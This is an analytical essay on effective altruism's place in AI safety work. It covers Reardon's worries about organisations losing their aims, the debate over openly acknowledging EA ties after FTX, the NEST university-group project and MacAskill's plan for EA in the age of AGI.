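Reardon accepts that broad alliances have value, that labels like EA have unwelcome associations, and that the think tanks and official meetings are good moves. He does not want AI safety groups to stay small and pure, so his argument depends on how much influence they gain and how likely they are to lose sight of doing good.

Suppose a group could become five times as influential by moderating its message. If it would otherwise be certain to keep its aim, and its influence would have no value once it lost that aim, moderating is worthwhile as long as the risk of losing the aim is below four in five. The case for moderating is weaker if a group that has lost its aim does harm, for example by taking money and staff from better projects or by persuading governments that the problem is under control.

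But groups have options between full candour and silence. If a group loses 10% of its influence by being somewhat more explicit, but raises its chance of keeping the aim from 60% to 80%, it should be more explicit, because 0.9 × 80% is 72%, which is more than 60%. Reardon suggested something close to this to Ozzie, though he has no figures for either effect. It is much easier to defend than a general warning against compromise. If a group already has secure funding and a good reputation, a little more candour will probably harm it less than its leaders fear.

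### Why compare AI projects with factory farming and childhood disease?

Reardon wants people in AI safety to look regularly at suffering that is certainly happening now, such as the horrors of factory farming. He thinks anyone who claims their project helps the world most should have to explain why it matters more than reducing that suffering. This should expose speculative arguments and vague assumptions. For example, someone who works on reducing the regulatory burden on "downstream developers" (companies that build products on other companies' AI models) would have to say how that work makes a catastrophe less likely, and if they can't, it may just be a respectable thing to work on.

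Reardon suspects that most people now in AI safety first came to EA's wider circles because of problems like mothers burying children who died of disease, and the question of how much of their own money they would give up to prevent it. He finds it strange that people now want to distance themselves from that way of thinking.

This exercise can mislead people. Factory farming is vivid and certain, while a small reduction in the chance of extinction is neither, so a person who compares them by how they feel will tend to favour the animals even when the AI project would do more good. Effective altruists have long warned against choosing causes that way. Reardon's test works better if the person has to explain clearly what the project changes, how likely it is to work and how much is at stake.

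The test's usefulness also depends on who takes it. Reardon says feeling alien to vegans should be a warning sign, but that will mean little to someone who was never moved by animal suffering. Almost everyone thinks it is terrible for a child to die of a preventable disease, so that is probably the better comparison for most new recruits.

### Can people do this work without EA's ethics?

Claire Zabel, drawing on her experience as a program officer at Open Philanthropy, argued in *EA and Longtermism* that people can help reduce existential risk without accepting a theory about impartiality or the far future. Most people already don't want AI to kill them or their children. This is a serious problem for Reardon, because a parent's fear may well last longer than a philosophical commitment, and might even protect an organisation from drift.

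Reardon partly agrees. He calls preventing extinction the most robust source of value in AI safety, and a straightforward aim. But he doubts that the problem will stay simple enough for people to work on it without discussing what kind of future they want. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wants effective altruists to work on other issues that may matter, including the welfare and character of AI systems, the concentration of human power and the governance of space (*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, 2025). Fear of extinction gives little guidance on whether an AI system has interests or who should control other planets.

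Koehler's memo on AGI work called for an explicitly moral movement. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, she considered the objection that the field now knows what to do. She agreed that this was somewhat true in areas such as the governance of AI chips, but noted that worries about using AI to seize power had surfaced only recently. An engineer who protects an AI company's models from theft can do excellent work without an explicitly moral outlook. Such an outlook matters more for the people who decide what an organisation should work on next, so Reardon's worry applies mainly to them.

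### Is there time to reflect?

Short timelines seem to leave little time for reflection. They can also make other causes less important, as Aldred showed with nuclear war. If the risk of a nuclear conflict is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one before transformative AI arrives is about 22% if AI is 50 years away, but only 7% if it is 15 years away. On this argument, an AI safety worker who expects AGI soon has less reason to keep reconsidering other problems.

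The calculation assumes that what happens before transformative AI matters little afterwards, except through its effect on how the AI turns out. Michael Aird, whose conversations with Aldred had inspired the calculation, thought this assumption was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true. He pointed out that people who campaigned for democracy and against slavery before the Industrial Revolution had predictably good effects after it. The argument also works less well for factory farming than for nuclear war, because the animals are suffering now, whatever happens in 15 years.

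Reardon is asking for a day of reflection every three months, which is less than 2% of a working year. One reader of his essay thought short timelines were the underlying cause of the problem, because people who feel rushed defer to quick expert judgements and stop checking their assumptions. The reader concluded that Reardon had understated the danger. Short timelines leave less time for values to drift, but they also leave less time to notice and correct mistakes, and they make it riskier to keep building influence for later.

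Reardon did not think things had reached a crisis. He wrote that, with some exceptions, the trade-offs did not seem too dumb yet, and that he trusted effective altruists more than most people to manage them. He named several people who do important AI safety work without losing touch with animal and human suffering, though he thought this was easier for individuals than for organisations.

Reardon also said his own fault was almost the opposite of the one he was criticising. People who identify only with AI safety stake everything on the bet with the highest expected value and risk losing themselves, whereas he retreats into caution and abstraction because he cares more about the idea of EA than about impact. He also believes that reflection matters for its own sake. These tendencies probably lead him to overestimate how much reflection AI safety needs, which is a reason to trust his account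 of how people lose their aims more than his sense of how far the problem has gone.

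## Openness about effective altruism and the rebuilding of local groups

Some people in AI safety play down their fear of extinction and also dodge questions about their links to EA. Reardon criticised this dodging in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, an essay from April 2025. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, and MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that its leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, a closely linked trading firm. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a proud effective altruist and major EA funder. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

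After the collapse, people who would once have happily called themselves effective altruists switched to "EA adjacent". Reardon cites as examples remarks by Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher there. He thought they sounded as if they barely knew EA, although both have had close personal ties to its most prominent figures.

Reardon thinks it's fine for people to stop mentioning EA, but that they should answer plainly when someone asks about their connection to it. Nobody has to promote a label forever, he says, and talking about AI safety without it can win the field wider support. But anyone who knows enough to ask probably knows part of the answer, so a vague reply won't fool them and makes an innocent connection look like something to hide. Someone at an AI company could say in two or three sentences that they were involved in EA for several years,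 still sympathise with its core ideas and see their current work as separate.

In a footnote, he adds that people who drop the label harm others in AI safety, most of whom have, or once had, a visible connection to EA. If they all disown it, the connection looks worse for everyone who still has one, so he thinks it is important that some people keep the name. This is in tension with his view that it is fine to stay silent. He says evasive answers backfire on the people who give them, but quietly dropping the label, which he allows, might benefit one person while harming the others.

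Reardon has himself accepted criticism for openly supporting EA. JWS (2023), a Forum user who began giving out joke awards that year, honoured him in the next round for defending EA on X when it was under attack there from all sides.

In the essay's main text, Reardon writes that most people would think it fair to call the quoted statements lies. In a footnote, he says that he is not calling them lies and does not endorse others doing so, partly because someone may have quoted the two women unfairly. One commenter pointed out that Askell's website fairly prominently shows her membership of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, which would be odd if she were trying to hide her past. Reardon replied that he had not conveyed how little of this behaviour is deliberate.

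### Why people avoid the label

Reardon suggests several causes, though he calls the essay "incomplete speculation". People born between about 1985 and 2000 were in higher education when even a loose connection to a known racist or sexist could seem ruinous, and when apologizing or explaining seemed to make things worse. Some effective altruists may also have trusted communications advisers whose cautious wording made them look weak. Others privately define a real effective altruist as a ruthless utilitarian, then deny being one to someone who only meant the people who go to EA conferences.

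Reardon thinks the main cause is trauma. An early member could have watched an undergraduate philosophy club grow within a decade into a movement with more than $40 billion behind it, then seen it lose over half of that in two or three days. Because EA was the centre of early members' lives, they assumed everyone else was watching and blaming them. Reardon thinks outsiders barely knew EA existed and cared far more about FTX's business and Bankman-Fried's lifestyle. His theory would explain why the people with the deepest roots in EA seem keenest to deny them. But they also have the most to lose from the association, so self-interest would explain this too.

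Several commenters offered other explanations. One had promoted EA since 2012 but stopped after complaining to community leaders about an influential blogger's politics and getting what felt like a very weak response. This commenter thought others might have felt similarly betrayed over FTX if they believed leaders had known something was wrong and kept quiet. Another user disputed the facts about the blogger. The first commenter replied that a feeling of betrayal drives people away whether or not it is justified. That is true, but the remedy depends on whether the leaders did anything wrong.

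The same commenter suggested that people fear confusion over what the brand means, just as a liberal Episcopalian might hesitate to say "I'm a Christian" to someone who has only heard of Mormons. Someone else thought this explanation fitted Anthropic best, because its staff have already decided to try to build AGI, while many effective altruists think it very important to debate whether anyone can do so safely.

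Trauma cannot fully explain the reluctance, which began before FTX's collapse. One commenter recalled that many people in Britain who worked on EA causes already avoided the name before 2020. Betrayal and confusion are also better explanations for dropping the label than for dodging questions about it, because someone who feels betrayed can say so, and someone who fears being misunderstood can say which parts of EA they accept. Reardon replied similarly to people who say they don't do labels.

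### When a neutral name helps

*300 pledges pitching effective giving at Middlebury College*, a guide to running a campus pledge drive, advises of the words "effective altruism", "Just don't say these words", because the label has negative associations for some people. Results from one college don't show how many pledges the drive would have lost by using the name, but the advice is sensible for a short conversation with a stranger. It is also compatible with Reardon's rule, as long as organisers answer honestly when a student asks about EA. A commenter from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, follows that rule. PauseAI welcomes people who do not share all of EA's ideas, so the commenter identifies less with EA than before, but explains the connection and endorses EA's principles when asked.

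Reardon accepts much the same case for AI safety as a field. In March 2026, he called it a worthwhile experiment to build a professional field that asks for no pledges, veganism or unusual philosophy, because nobody can achieve much by waiting for everyone else to adopt their worldview. He complains that when FTX collapsed, this field became the only refuge, and almost nobody stayed to look after EA. MacAskill similarly says that Zabel's 2022 proposal that recruiters talk more about existential risk and less about EA may have been good advice then, but that the shift has since gone too far.

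In a later Forum comment, Reardon separated two kinds of reputation. People properly earn one kind by being honest, attentive, transparent and fair. They get the other by doing popular things, and he thinks pursuing it is one way to lose yourself. His example was whether to hire a much-maligned former convict who is the best person for a job. In his view, an organisation that rejects the candidate only because of what others will think has no principled reason to keep defending shrimp or future generations when people mock it for that. He also argued that people who choose what to do based on what is popular would lose respect if others found out.

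The distinction is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared reputation. When Reardon complains about people who abandon the EA label, he assumes that one person's conduct affects how outsiders see the rest. An unpopular decision made under EA's name does too. Reardon answers that there should be unpopular effective altruists and unpopular EA organisations, and that they should not manage one another's image. Manuel Allgaier, a former director of EA Germany, instead advises people who start projects under the EA brand to tell CEA or an experienced community builder first, and perhaps to test a risky project on a small scale or without the name. That would prevent some mistakes without giving anyone a veto.

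### Fans before players

The first of Reardon's *12 theses on EA*, which he cross-posted from his newsletter to the Forum in November 2025, is that EA should be big and pluralist. He argues that if the community agrees too narrowly on what is best, it puts off many people at the start and loses others who would have worked on its second or third choice. If it demands too much, most of those who agree with it will leave as well. He wants EA to accept several reasonable readings of its principles and to ask little enough that anyone who understands the project can belong.

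He compares this to sport. EA organisations recruit players (people to work for them), when he thinks they should recruit fans (people who follow the work and donate). When he first came across EA, people mostly talked about where to give, and he felt that everyone was on an equal footing. Many good leaders later came from that group. He believes it is easier to get a fan to take a job than to turn a job-seeker into both a fan and a star. His evidence is his own memory of a much smaller movement, and he admits the matter is more complicated. But the approach clearly helps people who never get a job, because fans still have a reason to stay.

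Most applicants won't get a job in the field. Reardon mentions vacancies with 300 applicants each, and says recruiters should warn newcomers early that there is plenty of work, but only for exceptional candidates. One commenter disliked this framing. In a demanding part of AI research, the commenter had found that only one in ten or twenty people who already knew related areas took to the work, and that nobody could predict which ones. Another noted that fashions in AI safety change, so someone who seemed unsuited to research on the inner workings of models might later have been very good at testing what models can do. Reardon agrees that recruiters can't tell who is exceptional, so his advice works better as a warning about the odds than as a way of selecting people.

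He also described what 80,000 Hours could have done instead of turning to AGI. Its staff would research a reasonably diverse set of jobs and causes that might plausibly do the most good, explain how they settle the hardest disagreements, and leave the decision to readers. He assumes readers are at least as able to make that decision as the staff. That is doubtful when the reader is a student with a free weekend and the staff have studied the question for years. But readers know more about their own abilities, and the plan would give them current research to consider alongside that knowledge. It would also take much of the staff time that 80,000 Hours has moved to AI.

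Many effective altruists believe that somebody will build powerful AI once the necessary inputs exist. Prompted by an essay from the AI start-up Mechanize, Reardon asked what would follow from a stronger claim that challenges AI safety itself, namely that the kinds of AI that are easiest to build and maintain will prevail whatever anyone does. If so, nobody could steer the outcome, and effective altruists would do best to give whatever they can spare to those who need it more. He told a commenter that the claim seemed overstated, and there are good reasons to agree with him. As commenters replied, what is easiest to build depends partly on the research, norms and laws that people choose, and a delay can be valuable even if the result is inevitable.

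### The Network for EA Support & Training

Reardon's reason for rebuilding local groups follows from his case for openness. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026), his essay introducing NEST, he argues that people who hide the moral reasons for their work will never inspire successors, so their motive is lost when they retire or burn out. He had started looking for a co-founder in March 2026, and found Sarah Bluhm. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff profile *Sarah Bluhm*, she had mentored university organisers there and run an EA group at Aalto University in Finland.

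NEST trains the people who run the groups. Reardon explained in *Building Ideas-First EA* that its plan by June 2026 was to concentrate on seven North American universities, from a list that included Harvard, Stanford, Michigan and Toronto. He said that a few groups, such as those at Chicago and Yale, were thriving, but many had only one to three committed members and some universities had no group. NEST offers organisers individual coaching, multi-day workshops, visiting speakers and up to $20,000 for a group's expenses. It may also hire full-time organisers to cover one or two universities each.

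The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives organisers lighter support. In its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, a new organiser starts with an introductory call, three one-hour calls with a mentor and some optional workshops. Kairos supports student groups devoted to AI safety.

Reardon calls NEST's approach "ideas-first", in contrast to groups that steer members towards particular careers. Organisers learn about 200 concepts from economics, philosophy, game theory and statistics, and practise asking questions and giving context without pitching a cause or a job. He thinks the world is still short of good ideas about how to help, and that filling vacancies won't produce them. Most of the learning should happen in small conversations in which people try to understand a view before they disagree with it. He suggests attracting students with a stall where organisers donate 20 cents for every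 push-up a student does. The student picks the charity from several causes and explains the choice.

NEST's *Pluralistic EA stewardship* considers a group open enough if someone passionate about global health and someone passionate about AI governance would both feel they belong, and neither would find their ideas treated as inferior. It also lists core tenets, including that all sentient beings are equal. Many people who want to fight malaria or prevent an AI catastrophe would not accept that, so the groups may be more open about causes than about ethics.

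Reardon does not expect large groups. He estimates that a campus has at least 20 people who already sympathise with EA, and three to ten times as many who enjoy big questions, which makes 80 to 220 people if there are 20 sympathisers. He says organisers should regard reaching 2% of a campus as a wild success. At a university of 30,000 students, that would be 600 people, far more than his minimum of 20 sympathisers implies.

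Not everyone thinks the old kind of community can come back. One commenter on the March essay found it hard to design a programme that suits both students who think AI is the biggest thing happening and students who think it is hype. Reardon replied that an EA group should be where people form their worldview, so he wants both kinds of student in the room. His answer is reasonable for first discussions, but the commenter's point was that the group loses half its audience once it discusses details.

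Another commenter, who works outside AI, said they now gained little from EA conferences full of people working on something else. Reardon largely accepted this for specialists. He sees EA as a place to decide what to specialise in, and afterwards to stay motivated and informed about the world's other needs. That may be why he began with universities, where most people haven't yet chosen a specialism.

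It is too early to judge NEST by results, since it had none to report at its launch and the first full academic term after that began only in autumn 2026. In *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do*, alejoacelas (2026) counted NEST among the most exciting projects to come out of EA in recent years. When a reader asked there who funds it, alejoacelas listed possible funders for such projects but did not answer the question. Reardon and Bluhm do not name a funder in their launch posts either. Reardon's comments in March suggest that he meant to use the limited support for broader EA work that comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

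Even with more time, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether NEST works. Reardon said of the project, "I'm not maximizing impact. I'm maximizing EA ideas." He thinks other programmes put too much effort into counting participants who enter approved jobs. He plans to judge NEST by whether students push back on his views in ways that impress him and whether he learns important things from them. He would also consider it a failure if very few went on to ambitious, useful work. His impressions may guide him well but won't persuade a sceptical funder. NEST could ask students to compare two unfamiliar causes before they join and again a year later, and have strangers grade the answers without knowing which came first. That would measure the skill he wants to teach without rewarding any particular conclusion.

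### MacAskill's alternative

MacAskill's October 2025 essay about EA in the age of AGI starts from a similar worry, that people have come to see EA as a legacy movement. He wants EA to continue its existing work and make the whole transition to a society with AGI one of its main missions. He rejects letting the movement fade away or returning it to its classic causes, such as global health and farm animals. His list of neglected problems includes the welfare and character of AI systems, the governance of space, coups carried out with AI, threats to democracy and the use of AI to improve human reasoning.

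He roughly estimated that at least 30% of what EA courses teach might cover problems outside AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health, and that about half of EA's online debate might concern the transition. About 15% of people would work on the newer problems at first, rising to 30% or more. He argued that AI safety already has training programmes and well-paid jobs, whereas many of the other problems have almost nobody preparing to work on them. Working on them also requires people who change their minds quickly, which he thinks effective altruists are unusually willing to do.

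Critics doubted that EA was the right place for this work. One researcher already working on several of the problems would not want to double the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers leaned towards judging actions only by their consequences. Another commenter feared that people would build careers and status on their proposed solutions, then resist the conclusion that only a pause of decades would give enough time. MacAskill answered that short delays help too. He thinks stretching a rapid AI takeoff from six months to a year would be much easier than stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would gain at least as much, since both double the time available.

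MacAskill and Reardon agree about openness. MacAskill thinks that after FTX, EA's leaders began asking what was good for the brand when they should have asked what was true and important, and he wants experienced effective altruists to acknowledge their affiliation publicly. Both men care more about the quality of EA's thinking than about the movement's size, though Reardon also wants it to grow. Reardon is glad that MacAskill helps lead Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, but says EA will be winning only when a new generation eclipses MacAskill and the other founders.

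MacAskill and Reardon disagree about how much to decide in advance. MacAskill has a list of problems and wants more people to work on them, though he says they should make up their own minds. Reardon would teach the concepts and let students follow their own reasoning. If a group's members studied the arguments carefully for a year and then mostly chose global health, Reardon would call that a success as long as they had reasoned well. MacAskill would respect their choice, but might reasonably ask whether the organisers had taught the newer problems properly, since he worries that "principles-first" can become a cover for promoting the same old causes. His worry is fair for NEST, because students who arrive with familiar causes in mind may never think of digital minds or space law unless somebody raises them.

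The two plans can still work together. Reardon wants groups to discuss politics after AGI alongside medical trials and housing policy, and in July 2026 alejoacelas drafted a course based on MacAskill's essay that a NEST group could use. MacAskill also gave student groups a reason to look beyond technical AI safety. He estimated that a 20-year-old member needs about three years to start contributing to that field, so a student who joined in autumn 2026 would be ready in late 2029, too late to help if AGI arrives before then. Many of the other problems on his list would still need work after AGI arrives.
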